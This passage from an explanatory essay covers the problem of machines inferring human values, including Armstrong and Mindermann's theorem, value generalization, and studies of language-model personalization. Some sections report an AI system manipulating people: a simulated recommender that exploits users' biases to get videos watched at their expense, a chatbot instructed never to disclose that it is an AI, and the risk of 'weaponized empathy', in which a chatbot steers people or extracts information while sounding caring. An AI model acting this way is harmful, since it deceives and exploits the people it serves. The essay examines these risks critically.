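Another way to close the gap is to assume that one reward is known. Lee and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust describe, studied readers of serialized fiction and set the value of giving up on a story at zero. They could then measure how much readers valued each chapter relative to giving up. These estimates depend on the zero being correct, but someone who stops reading to get some sleep may value stopping quite highly.

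People's choices also depend on their beliefs, which are unknown too. The owner might choose coffee because she thinks the tea has run out. Researchers who studied professional tennis players instead assumed that a server wants to win the game, and used where players served to infer what they believed about their chances.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

The contrary tea lover is a different kind of problem, because no change of scene gives her away. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that she is one case of something general. They describe a person with three terms:

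- The *policy*, π, is what the person does in every possible situation, including situations she never meets.
- The *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. It stands for what she wants.
- The *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all her skill, biases and mistakes.

The planner p, the reward function R and the policy π are related by p(R) = π. At best, a machine can observe only the policy, and it has to work out both the planner and the reward function from that. This is like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say what they are.

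Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. If the owner's planner makes her have coffee at seven regardless of what she wants, then her having coffee is compatible with her wanting coffee, tea, or anything else.

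They then construct three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward function, each of which fits everything a person does:

1. *She wants nothing.* Her reward is always 0, and she acts as she does by rote.
2. *She wants to do exactly what she does.* Each action she takes has a reward of 1 and every other action has a reward of 0. She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so she never makes a mistake.
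3. *She wants to do anything except what she does.* Each action she takes has a reward of −1, every other action has a reward of 0, and she always takes the worst one available.

Better prediction can't help to choose among these, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the machine can already predict perfectly what its owner would do in any situation, such as if the coffee machine broke or a neighbour offered her tea. Watching her for longer would only confirm those predictions, without identifying the value behind her choices.

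Acting on a guess about what she wants can then go badly. *Regret* here means the difference between the most reward a person could have had and the reward the machine's actions bring her. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and his colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under at least one reward function it can't rule out. Suppose a robot serves either coffee or tea, and its owner's reward is 1 for the drink she likes and −1 for the other. If the robot always brings the wrong drink, its regret is 2, the worst possible. If it tosses a coin, she gets 0 on average where she could have had 1, so its regret is 1 whichever drink she likes. Without some assumption about her, the robot can't guarantee a regret below 1.

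### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the same facts, scientists prefer the simplest, a habit known as Occam's razor. A machine could choose among explanations of people's behavior in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output, and argue that choosing the simplest explanations by this measure leads to the wrong ones.

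Any pair that fits a person has to generate her policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The degenerate pairs add only a line or two to that program, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. An explanation that a sensible friend would accept needs a longer program, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A shopper's policy contains the prices she would pay but not which of them are too high, so a sensible account of her has to add how far this bias moves her in each case.

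They offer this last part as a conjecture, and it is open to doubt. People may really have something like wants and a planning process in their heads. If so, a program that used both might be the shortest way to generate their behaviour, and the degenerate pairs, which need the policy first, would be slightly longer. Physicists similarly expect the simplest law of nature to be shorter than a list of everything that ever happens.

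This objection doesn't rule out the contrary tea lover. For every pair of planner and reward function, there is another in which the person wants the exact opposite and her planner always chooses what she wants least. A program that searches for the smallest number is about as short as one that searches for the largest, so the two pairs are about equally simple. Occam's razor might rule out the explanation that the woman wants nothing, but it gives no good reason to conclude that she likes coffee rather than that she hates it and always chooses against her own wishes.

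### What the replies achieve

People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree in their conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Observation can't supply these assumptions. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values should override tastes when the two conflict. When programmers label data or correct what looks like an error, they build some of these assumptions into the system without noticing, because the assumptions are so obvious.

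This reply doesn't refute the theorem, but it explains how people infer values despite it. It also works better for some values than for others. Nobody would take the contrary tea lover seriously without a story like the doctor's advice. But when a man tells everyone that his family comes first and works seventy hours a week, some of his friends will think he values his work more than he admits, and others will think he is failing to live by his values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such disagreements are common. One study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

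A second reply is that psychologists know a good deal about how people make mistakes, so engineers can build those faults into the planner. Noisy rationality handles repeated mistakes badly. If a woman sets her alarm for six every night and turns it off every morning, it treats each morning as more evidence that she wants to lie in. Owain Evans and his colleagues wrote planners that can be short-sighted or give too much weight to the present, and inferred a person's faults and wants together. Such a model could infer that she wants to get up and is bad at it. This is an improvement, but someone had to decide beforehand that turning off the alarm might be a fault and setting it was not. A machine that allows for no faults must infer that people who drive without seat belts care little about dying. But each fault it allows for lets more reward functions fit the same behaviour, and with enough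 faults it can explain any behaviour.

Recent work makes assumptions of this sort weaker or more explicit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) doesn't require anyone in the data to behave perfectly. It uses a declared limit on how far each person falls short, and recovers a set of possible reward functions instead of a single one. If the limit for the coffee drinker is half a unit a morning, she can't value tea a whole unit more than coffee, because she would be losing a whole unit every morning. The limit is an assumption of the kind the theorem requires, and a person has to set it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes a different assumption, that people behave in the same way throughout. Someone who has just moved to a country with unfamiliar food is still finding out what she likes, so her first few orders are partly experiments.

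Asking her what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because speech is also behaviour, and her policy already includes what she would say if asked. A planner that makes her act against her wants could make her misreport them too. To use her answers, a machine has to assume that people are more or less right about some subjects. Readers debated which subjects those are in the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay about machines that would learn what people want well enough to do better for them than they could do for themselves. One proposal amounted to treating anything people do as a possible mistake, except what they say about how they want their lives to go. Its proposer replied that he was almost certainly mistaken about that too. Asking doesn't refute the theorem, because it relies on an added assumption. It is still very useful, since it is much easier to believe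 that she is honest about tea than to work out her planner from scratch.

The theorem covers all evidence except evidence from inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player named Alice, who has a full house with kings and tens. Her opponent, Bob, can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice may call because she wants his money and trusts the odds, or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win and takes his confidence as a sign that he will. The two motives are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

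If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code. If it calculates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, she is after the money. If it estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad, she is after Bob. With a human Alice, the evidence would have to come from her brain, and a neuroscientist would first need to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob. That also takes some interpretation, but further research into how brains work might answer it.

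### Motives in a game of points

A recent experiment shows how much a machine can learn once it has assumed a planner. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had 73 undergraduates play a game in small groups for course credit. In each round, one player had eight seconds to choose between two splits of points, such as 2 for herself and 5 for the other player, or 3 for herself and 1 for the other. The other player tried to predict her choice and then saw it. The computer drew each of the four payoffs at random from 1 to 5, so there were 625 possible rounds.

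The model works like the coffee robot, but with more possibilities. It starts with a spread of guesses about how much a player cares about her own points, the other player's points, being behind and being ahead. After each choice, it uses the noisy-rationality formula to give more weight to the guesses that made that choice likely. The researchers compared 526 ways of combining these motives into a single value and chose one with seven adjustable numbers.

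The random payoffs were necessary because different motives can lead to the same choices. Suppose one player gives her own points a weight of 1 and the other player's a weight of 0.2. A second player gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.5, so she is kinder, but she also enjoys being ahead and gets an extra 0.3 for each point of her lead. If the formula adds these up, the two players value every split identically. Stanley and colleagues avoided this problem by separately measuring how players felt about being ahead and about being behind.

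On average, players gave their own points a weight of 0.68 and a stranger's points a weight of 0.05. A third gave the stranger's points a negative weight, as if they would give up points to see the other player lose. After excluding players with negative weights, the researchers put the ratio of own weight to stranger's weight at about nine to one among the remaining 30. About 68% of players minded being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of what most earlier studies found.

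To check the method, the researchers simulated players with known motives and tried to recover those motives from 60 choices each. The correlation between true and recovered numbers was 0.86 for caring about the other player and 0.83 for self-interest, where 1 would be perfect. It averaged 0.63 over all seven numbers and fell below 0.4 for two that describe how quickly feelings grow with the size of a payoff. Real people are probably harder to read, since the simulated players followed the model's own formula. Even in this very simple game, the data did not settle which formula best describes how people choose. A second formula, in which players judge points as gains or losses from a middling score of 3, described 37 of the 73 players better than the first.

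Eight players gave their own points a negative weight, and Stanley and colleagues describe them as masochistic or self-sacrificing. They argue that strategy can't explain these players, because taking fewer points brings no later advantage. But the model assumes that people tend to choose what they value, so it has to infer that anyone who reliably takes fewer points wants fewer. A student who mistakenly believed that low scores win would have made the same choices. The researchers checked that participants understood the game, which makes such a mistake less likely, but the choices alone couldn't rule it out.

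In another experiment, 83 people watched computer players whose motives the researchers had fixed, and predicted what the players would do next. The model matched these predictions much better than models without memory or learning. It also outperformed more than 15,000 models that sort players into a few types, such as selfish or competitive. People seem to infer one another's motives roughly as the model does, which fits Armstrong and Mindermann's suggestion that people share assumptions about how desires lead to actions.

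### Learning people's weaknesses

A machine that models people's biases in order to find their values ends up with information about both. Gorman and Armstrong think the information about biases is more dangerous. With only that information, a machine can get someone to serve its goals by exploiting her biases, whereas with only information about her values, it has to offer her something she values.

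They built a simulation of a system that recommends one video a day, chosen from 1,000, and tries to get the user to watch to the end. Five features of each video relate to what the user enjoys, such as the genre, and five relate to tricks that work on her, such as cliffhangers. The chance that she finishes a video is exp(−d² − t²), where d is how far the video is from her tastes and t is how far it is from the tricks she falls for. Her benefit from the video is 10 − 100d², compared with 0 for doing something else, so the tricks don't benefit her.

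A video that suits her well but doesn't hook her, with d² = 0.05 and t² = 0.6, is worth +5 to her, and she has a 52% chance of finishing it. A video that suits her less but hooks her, with d² = 0.15 and t² = 0.05, is worth −5, and she has an 82% chance of finishing it. A system built to maximize completed views will choose the second.

Across 150 simulated users, a system given both their tastes and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos and left them with an average benefit of about −2.4. With another system, which chose whichever video the user would like best, users finished only about 46% of the videos, but their average benefit was about +3. Systems that started with partial information produced results closer to the first system's as they learned. The one that started with only users' tastes did the least harm at first, but got worse because it was learning which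 tricks worked.

The simulation can't show how large the effect is in real life, where feeds ranked by clicks raise further problems, covered in a later section. Its formula treats tastes and weaknesses symmetrically, and the harm comes as much from the goal of getting videos watched as from the system's information about people. But the system that left people worse off had a perfect model of their values, which is what inverse reinforcement learning tries to produce, and used it to get them to watch videos.

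Gorman and Armstrong conclude that machines should learn values directly rather than learn people's biases first and then deduce values from behaviour. This advice is awkward to follow because modelling biases is one of the main ways to tell a value from a mistake. A robot that learns its owner wants tea but reaches for coffee when half asleep could help her by moving the kettle to the front of the counter, but a coffee company could use the same finding to keep her buying coffee.

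## Extending known values to situations a person has never met

Even if a robot correctly interpreted everything its owner ever did, it would have evidence only about things she has had a chance to choose. For example, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2023) writes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but nothing in his behaviour shows this because he has never found one there.

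He calls this the *value generalization problem*. He describes a person's values as a function V that gives each outcome a number for how she would judge it if she came across it. A person can therefore value things she has never thought about. A machine can learn about V for some outcomes from her behaviour, but it could be right about all of those and still be wrong about every other outcome.

In the scorpion case, there is no action to interpret. This is different from the problem that one action can fit many values, which de Font-Reaulx illustrates with a shopper who picks up a can of anchovies and may have mistaken it for tuna.

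*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a common check for a milder form of this problem, in which engineers hide some of a person's recorded behaviour from the machine and see whether it can predict the hidden part. This is useful, but the hidden behaviour still comes from situations the person has been in, so the check doesn't test whether the machine can extend their values to situations they have never met. This gap matters more as machines become more capable. A music player only has to predict what its owner would like to hear next, whereas a machine that could release a new technology would have to predict what people would think of outcomes that have never occurred.

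### From Macron's cousin to a flu vaccine

De Font-Reaulx doesn't know Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is highly confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He builds his solution on the way people reach conclusions like this:

1. People hold many of their values because they serve other values. The cousin presumably wants to stay healthy, and a scorpion could sting him.
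2. Anyone who knows what a person basically cares about, and what she believes causes what, can work out her attitude to something new.
3. People do this all the time, even for strangers and for things the stranger has never considered.
4. A machine that modelled the same links could do it too.

He also gives a formula for working out a person's attitude from her other values and her beliefs about what causes what. The value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person values:

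V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

The first bracket is what the person expects for x if o happens, and the second is what she expects if it doesn't. P stands for her own estimates of the chances, right or wrong.

His example is a woman named Miriam who is considering a flu vaccine. Suppose having flu is worth −10 to her and not having it is worth 0. She thinks her chance of catching it is 0.1 with the vaccine and 0.4 without. The injection is worth −0.5, because her arm will ache.

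- With the vaccine: (−10 × 0.1) + (0 × 0.9) = −1
- Without it: (−10 × 0.4) + (0 × 0.6) = −4
- Impact: −1 − (−4) = 3
- Total value of the vaccine: −0.5 + 3 = +2.5

If she were already immune, the vaccine would make no difference to her chances and its value would fall to −0.5.

De Font-Reaulx complains that most work on value learning leaves these links out. A utility function can record that Miriam values the vaccine at 2.5, but not that she values it *because* it lowers her risk of flu. If she learned that this year's vaccine doesn't work, a machine with only the number would go on booking her appointments. A machine with the links could also evaluate something new. Suppose a company launches a nasal spray that cuts the risk from 0.4 to 0.3 and is unpleasant enough to count as −0.2. The spray would be worth −0.2 + (10 × 0.1) = +0.8 to her, and the machine could work that out before she had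 heard of it.

De Font-Reaulx also reasons in the other direction, from Miriam getting vaccinated to her wanting to avoid flu, but this inference is much less secure. If avoiding flu is her only reason, then 0.3 times the badness of flu must be more than 0.5, so flu is at least 1.67 points bad for her. At 1.67 the nasal spray isn't quite worth it, and at 10 it clearly is, so her one vaccination doesn't show whether she would want the spray. She may also have had a different reason, such as protecting a father with weak lungs, in which case she might not get vaccinated in a year when he is living abroad.

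Adding up the effects can also go wrong. If flu would make Miriam miss a wedding, a machine that lists both "flu" and "missing the wedding" will count the wedding twice, since missing it is part of what makes the flu bad. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives mathematical conditions under which one can calculate value link by link along a diagram of causes, and shows that the calculation can fail when the diagram doesn't meet them.

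### Similar people and similar things

Music services predict what people will like without needing information about why they like it. De Font-Reaulx notes that Spotify successfully predicts whether he will like bands he has never heard, using data on what other people listen to.

The same approach can sometimes carry preferences from one subject to another. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a language model that used five examples to adapt to users in five subject areas it had not trained on. The method reduced the performance lost when changing subjects by 47.9%. It had more trouble with new users who had no history.

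De Font-Reaulx doubts that statistics can cover everything people care about. Some outcomes have no precedents, and many situations are too personal to have good ones. Few people, for example, have had to decide whether to sell a dead brother's boat to pay for his daughter's wedding. For music and food, where many people have faced nearly the same choice and their reasons hardly matter, the choices of people with similar tastes are probably the better guide. Reasoning from one value to another should work better when the situation is rare but its consequences are easy to foresee.

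A machine can also extend known values to a new situation by comparing it with familiar ones. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) imagine a robot that is penalized for stealing candy and should conclude that it mustn't do other harmful things either. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and had people rate them for morality and similarity to one another. A simulated learner got feedback on 25 of the actions and then had to choose well among the other 25. It did better when its measure of similarity between actions was closer to people's ratings.

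The pattern held for other ratings, including honesty and fairness, but human-like similarity didn't significantly help with unseen actions for one of the ten, the difficulty of an action. Wynn and colleagues suspect that this is because difficulty depends so much on the person. The learner also had to match ratings averaged over 20 people, so the experiment is better evidence about shared values than about values particular to one person. Similarity also has to be of the right kind. A scorpion looks more like a crayfish than a gas leak, but people want a scorpion out of the bedroom for roughly the same reason they want a gas leak fixed.

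### Where the reasons run out

Hume noticed that a chain of reasons has to end somewhere. In a passage de Font-Reaulx quotes, a man says he exercises to stay healthy and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason for hating pain. No formula can derive the values at the end of such chains from other values, so a machine has to learn them from people's behaviour or by asking, which requires assumptions about what people want and what mistakes they make.

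The best reply is that people may have few basic values, and that they share many of them. If a machine knew ten basic values, it could work out attitudes to thousands of things. De Font-Reaulx denies that human values are irreducibly complex, and cites neuroscience research that explains motivation as the brain calculating expected value in a common currency. But a common currency doesn't imply a small number of basic values, just as a shop can price any number of goods in pounds. His own list of things people value includes burgers, free speech, the survival of the tiger and Liverpool scoring. It is hard to see how a machine could infer from a person's other values that he supports Liverpool rather than Everton.

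People with the same basic values may weigh them differently. Suppose Miriam's brother also dislikes flu, but rates it only −1. The vaccine is then worth −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2 to him, so he won't get it. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with this by splitting the learning in two. The machine learns what it means for an option to serve each value, then uses one person's choices to learn how that person ranks the values.

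The weights hardly matter in the scorpion case, because everything the cousin is likely to care about counts against the scorpion. They matter a great deal for the man who values loyalty and honesty and has never had to choose between them. A machine could correctly predict that reporting a friend's theft would be honest but disloyal. It would then have to subtract the weight of one value from the weight of the other, though he has never settled either weight.

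A value can also rest on a false belief. De Font-Reaulx imagines a smoker who thinks smoking has a negligible effect on his health and would not smoke if he thought otherwise. Suppose he gets 2 points of pleasure from smoking and values serious illness at −100. If smoking didn't change his chance of illness, as he believes, it would be worth +2 to him. If it really raises the chance by 0.1, it is worth 2 − 10 = −8. Such cases are probably common, since judgments that one thing will lead to another usually contain "a conjectural element", as the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright puts it in a passage quoted in *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (2022).

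De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help the man smoke. His model stores the man's beliefs separately from what he cares about, so a machine using it could at least detect the problem. If it calculated both +2 and −8, it could tell him about the health risk and let him reconsider, which a machine that had learned only that he likes cigarettes could not do. Telling him is less presumptuous than acting on what he would want if he were better informed.

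The hardest case is a new situation that changes the person. Suppose a woman who has always put her career first takes in her late sister's six-year-old. A machine that reasons from her existing values might predict that she'll resent giving up her evenings to the child, but a year later she may care more about those evenings than about her career. De Font-Reaulx defines a value by how the person would judge the outcome on encountering it, which seems to favour her later view, but she has to decide whether to take in the child before she holds that view. The machine could try to predict the change from what happened to other people who took in a child, but it would still need a way to choose between her current values and her later ones.

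A more modest reply is that machines should treat such predictions as guesses and check them again later. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a test of AI assistants, names both ways of failing to do this. *Epistemic overreach* is building an answer around an assumption about the user without identifying it as one, and *staleness* is acting on a preference the user has since given up.

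### Does a language model learn the value or the surface?

Language models have read a great deal about why people want things, which might help them extend values to new situations. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, and these doctors all happen to practise family medicine. An assistant could conclude that she wants to understand her treatment, or that she likes family doctors. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce an experiment that tests which conclusion models draw.

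The researchers showed each model a user's past choices between pairs of AI tools. The chosen tool always combined a certain value, such as avoiding harm, with a certain surface feature, such as formal language. The rejected tool always combined a different value, such as justice, with a different feature, such as informal language. The researchers then swapped the features and had the model predict whether the user would pick the harm-avoiding tool with informal language or the justice-promoting tool with formal language. They used 11 values and 20 surface features in eight fields, including healthcare and law.

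Across 104,725 trials, nine models followed the value only 30% of the time overall, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Every model scored below chance, from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Giving them 40 examples instead of a handful made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. When the models reasoned step by step, the rate fell to 25%, apparently because they kept mentioning the surface features.

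These numbers don't quite show that the models were wrong, because the value and the surface feature predicted the user's choices equally well in the examples. Somebody who picks the formal tool 40 times may just like formality. Ashkinaze and colleagues call their design a worst case for this reason. More tellingly, the rate rose only to 33% when they explicitly instructed the models to go by the underlying value. Yet the models did well when told which values the options expressed, so they seem to have trouble spotting the value. People who knew a user's value predicted the matching choice in 91% of trials, but that was an easier task than working the value out from examples. All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

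Newer models have also had trouble with a more natural test. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) invented 100 users who reveal their preferences over long conversations. Each user has ten preferences that come up in the conversations and three that never do but follow from the same reasons. For example, a user who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics would probably also want eco-friendly cleaning products. All seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did worse on the preferences they had to infer than on those that had come up.

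A one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences raised every model's scores. With it, five of the seven scored higher on the unmentioned preferences than they had on the mentioned ones without it. Those five could evidently make the inference but mostly hadn't tried to before the reminder. The other two, GPT-5 and its smaller version, did not improve enough to pass that mark.

Prompting a model to use information about someone can lead it to apply preferences that are irrelevant to the request. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) treats every stored preference as something the model has to either apply or suppress, depending on the request. In an example from *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, a user who likes things hassle-free asks only whether DHL delivers to homes in Hoi An, but the assistant adds that the package will stay in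 DHL's custody the whole way.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACIFIC*, got better results by using personality traits, such as openness to new experiences, to link one preference to another. Traits serve a similar purpose to values here, though they aren't the same thing. On multiple-choice questions about invented users, accuracy was 46.25% with no information about the user, 67.5% with five of the user's preferences from a mixture of traits, and 82.5% with five that reflected the same trait as the question. None of these preferences answered the question directly. On a second set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99.25% with preferences that matched the question's trait.

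However, the researchers picked those preferences using labels that no real assistant would have. On the second set, a small model scored 63% when the researchers picked the preferences and 43% when a search tool trained to find useful ones picked them. Guessing would score 25%. From users' stated preferences, the small model always identified "high" traits, such as being open or outgoing, but it identified the less admired "low" traits correctly at most 40% of the time. Zhao and colleagues blame training that favours socially desirable answers. A model with this bias could mistake someone who loves her routine for an adventurer and plan her an adventurous holiday.

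Even accurate predictions wouldn't prove that a model had identified someone's value, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends testing any inferred pattern on new kinds of questions and checking the interpretation with people. Both of these 2026 experiments used fictional users, so researchers couldn't check the interpretations with them.

### Telling the machine why

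If examples don't show which feature matters, the person can say which one does. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated robot arms in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. In training, the preferred action was always to pick up the larger of two cubes, and the larger cube was always red and the smaller one blue. The researchers then swapped the colours.

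A system trained on these choices alone predicted the right preference 54% of the time. Adding a second task, in which the larger cube was blue, raised accuracy to 60%. When each choice in both tasks came with the reason "the cube is larger", accuracy rose to 82%, and it was still 78% when only a quarter of the choices came with reasons. The method represents a movement as a list of numbers, φ, and the reason as another, ψ. It isolates the part of the movement that lies along the reason, (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²)ψ, and trains the system to predict the preference from that part and treat the rest as neutral.

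Clearer instructions help in a similar way. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a robot learned from demonstrations and clarified instructions. On preferences it hadn't seen, its average win rate was 21.4% higher than that of a simpler system with ambiguous instructions.

This is much less work for people than writing down all their values. If Miriam said "because of my father" just once, at the clinic, a machine could make better guesses about masks, nasal sprays and visiting him with a cold. But the reasons in the cube experiment came from a program and were always correct, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may not be. The grandfather who settles quarrels would give "taking turns" as his reason. A machine trained this way would look for turns in everything he did and learn to disregard which child had had the worse day, even though that also affects his decisions.

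## Inferring values from conversation and a few answers

People often give their reasons without being asked. Someone complaining about her commute might mention that she turned down a promotion because the new office was too far from her mother's flat. Anyone listening has learned something about how she weighs her family against her career. Language models can pick up on remarks like this, and many people now chat with one regularly.

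### A month of chats with Day

In *AI and My Values*, Bhada Yun, Renn Su and April Yi Wang tested how much a model could infer about people's values from conversation. Twenty people chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 4. Each had to complete eight sessions of at least five minutes. On average, they sent 159 messages and talked for 3.3 hours, about five times the minimum. Topics included cheap chicken recipes, a rodeo, Taylor Swift and guilt about a PhD.

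The researchers instructed Day to act like a good friend and never to identify itself as an AI. The instructions that set up its character didn't mention values. But before each session of small talk, another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read everything the person had written so far and gave Day a strategy for getting to know them. One version of Gemini's instructions told it to work out the person's "core motivations, fears, values".

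Participants also filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire themselves. Each wrote three questions they would ask to decide whether they wanted someone as a friend, such as "What does love mean to you?"

In a long interview afterwards, the researchers showed each participant what the models had inferred from the chats. They started with a map of the topics discussed, which 18 of the 20 participants considered accurate. One participant said that if she kept telling Day about her job, its picture of her would be based on only that part of her life.

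A model then answered five questions as if it were the participant. One was about the duties of the wealthy, one was about whether a society needs strong communities more than individual freedom, and the other three were the participant's own. The model wrote four versions of each answer, each based on different information. Participants rated how much each version was like them, on the questionnaire's scale of 1 to 6, without knowing how the model had produced it.

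| What the model had to go on | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The person's questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random questionnaire scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Instructions to be the person's opposite | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Participants rated answers based on a month of their chats as only slightly more "like me" than answers based on the 19 numbers that summarize the questionnaire. Even that small lead may reflect writing style rather than values, because the chats also showed the model how each person writes, and a "like me" rating mixes what an answer says with how it sounds. The random version got middling scores, partly because its answers were pleasant and general enough to suit almost anyone.

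### Answering the questionnaire for someone else

Gemini 2.5 Pro also filled in all 57 items on each participant's behalf, giving a reason and evidence from the chats for every answer. It matched the participant's own answer exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.58.

Coming within one point is fairly easy on a six-point scale, since two people choosing at random would do it 44% of the time. The researchers also report weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when answers match no better than chance and 1 when they match perfectly. It was highest for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41). For independent thinking, the model came within one point 74.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.01. Presumably nearly everyone in the group said that forming their own opinions mattered to them. A model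 can come within one point for most people on such an item by giving everyone a high score, without identifying who cares about it more.

The model systematically overestimated self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself) and underestimated tradition, so it would rate a woman whose life revolves around her family's customs as more independent than she is. The researchers suspect it learned this bias from its training data. Zhao and colleagues found a similar bias towards admired personality traits.

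Other errors came from subjects that participants hadn't talked about. One man gave 5 out of 6 to the importance of living in a secure and stable country, but the model gave it 2 because the topic had never come up. Another gave 6 to caring for nature and the model gave it 2, although he had talked about meditation and thought that should have been a clue. A third gave 5 to being wealthy, and the model gave it 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab.

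The model could also make perceptive inferences. It correctly gave one man a 5 for national security by combining evidence from his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school.

People rarely mention what they take for granted, so silence is a particular problem for inferring unarticulated values. The woman who would never let a guest walk home alone could chat with Day for a month without the subject coming up, and the model might infer that she doesn't care about it.

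Participants then saw two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their own answers and the other on the model's. Fifteen of the 20 thought the chart based on their own answers represented them better. If they had chosen at random, 15 or more would have picked that chart only about 2% of the time. Of the five who preferred the model's chart, one realized she had misread some of the questions, and another said she had stuck too close to the middle of the scale.

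Even so, 13 of the 20, including at least eight who had preferred their own chart, left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Only seven thought that AI can *have* human values.

All the participants were in their twenties, with an average age of 23, and the researchers recruited them through personal and professional contacts. Many were changing countries, degrees or jobs, which can change what people value, so the results may not apply to older people with more settled lives. Both models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

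### Weaponized empathy

People seem to have been convinced in large part by the model's explanations. When the man who wanted a secure country read that he had never brought it up, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The researchers consider this a case of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, and think a fluent explanation led him to doubt a value he actually held, though he may instead have overstated his concern on the questionnaire.

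They warn of a more deliberate version of this, which they call *weaponized empathy*. A chatbot could sound caring and understanding when its developer has optimized its replies to steer people or get information out of them. People are practiced at judging one another's motives, such as money or status, and at noticing when a face doesn't match the words. Those skills help little with text from a system whose objectives come from its training. The participants could read the model's reasoning but had no way to check whether it served their interests.

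Gorman and Armstrong made the same point with a simulated video service that had a perfect model of its users' values and still left them worse off. A chatbot can also change what people believe their values are. Day had no hidden commercial aim, but it shows how easily people open up to a machine that claims to eat, sleep and feel pain.

Seventy percent of the participants said they weren't uneasy about seeing an AI analyse their conversations, but 85% worried about companies building profiles of people's values. The profiles can also cover people who never agreed to take part. One participant talked about her mother's politics and another about his roommate's habits.

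The researchers propose that chatbots first ask for the person's own view, then show the evidence for each conclusion and the case against it. They also want developers to separate comforting someone from suggesting what to do.

### VISTA and the eight questions

A month of conversation is a slow way to find out what someone values. Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, describe a system that starts from a few survey answers and uses them to make a language model answer more as that person would. It has three parts:

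1. *A value network.* This small network converts a person's answers into 32 numbers, with an estimate of how uncertain each one is. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean. Training adjusts the network until they help predict the person's other answers.
2. *A steering network.* This converts the 32 numbers into a direction, which the system adds to the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at layer 10. The language model itself stays the same for everyone.
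3. *A way of choosing questions.* The system asks whichever question should reveal most about the person's answers to other questions, then updates the 32 numbers and chooses again. It stops when the best remaining question would reveal much less than the first one did.

The value network predicts answers with nearly the same formula that the coffee robot used for drinks, except that the 32 numbers determine how much the person values each statement. A network like this can end up ignoring the person and predicting the average answer. To prevent that, Xu and colleagues invent a counterpart for each person in training who gives the opposite answers, and train the network to place the two at opposite points.

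Their main data come from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social attitudes. They used responses from 5,652 people in the US and the UK, who had each answered about 130 questions on subjects such as religion, politics and trust. The researchers turned the answers into choices between first-person statements, then tested the system on hidden answers from 848 people it hadn't trained on. "Contested" questions are those that split people fairly evenly.

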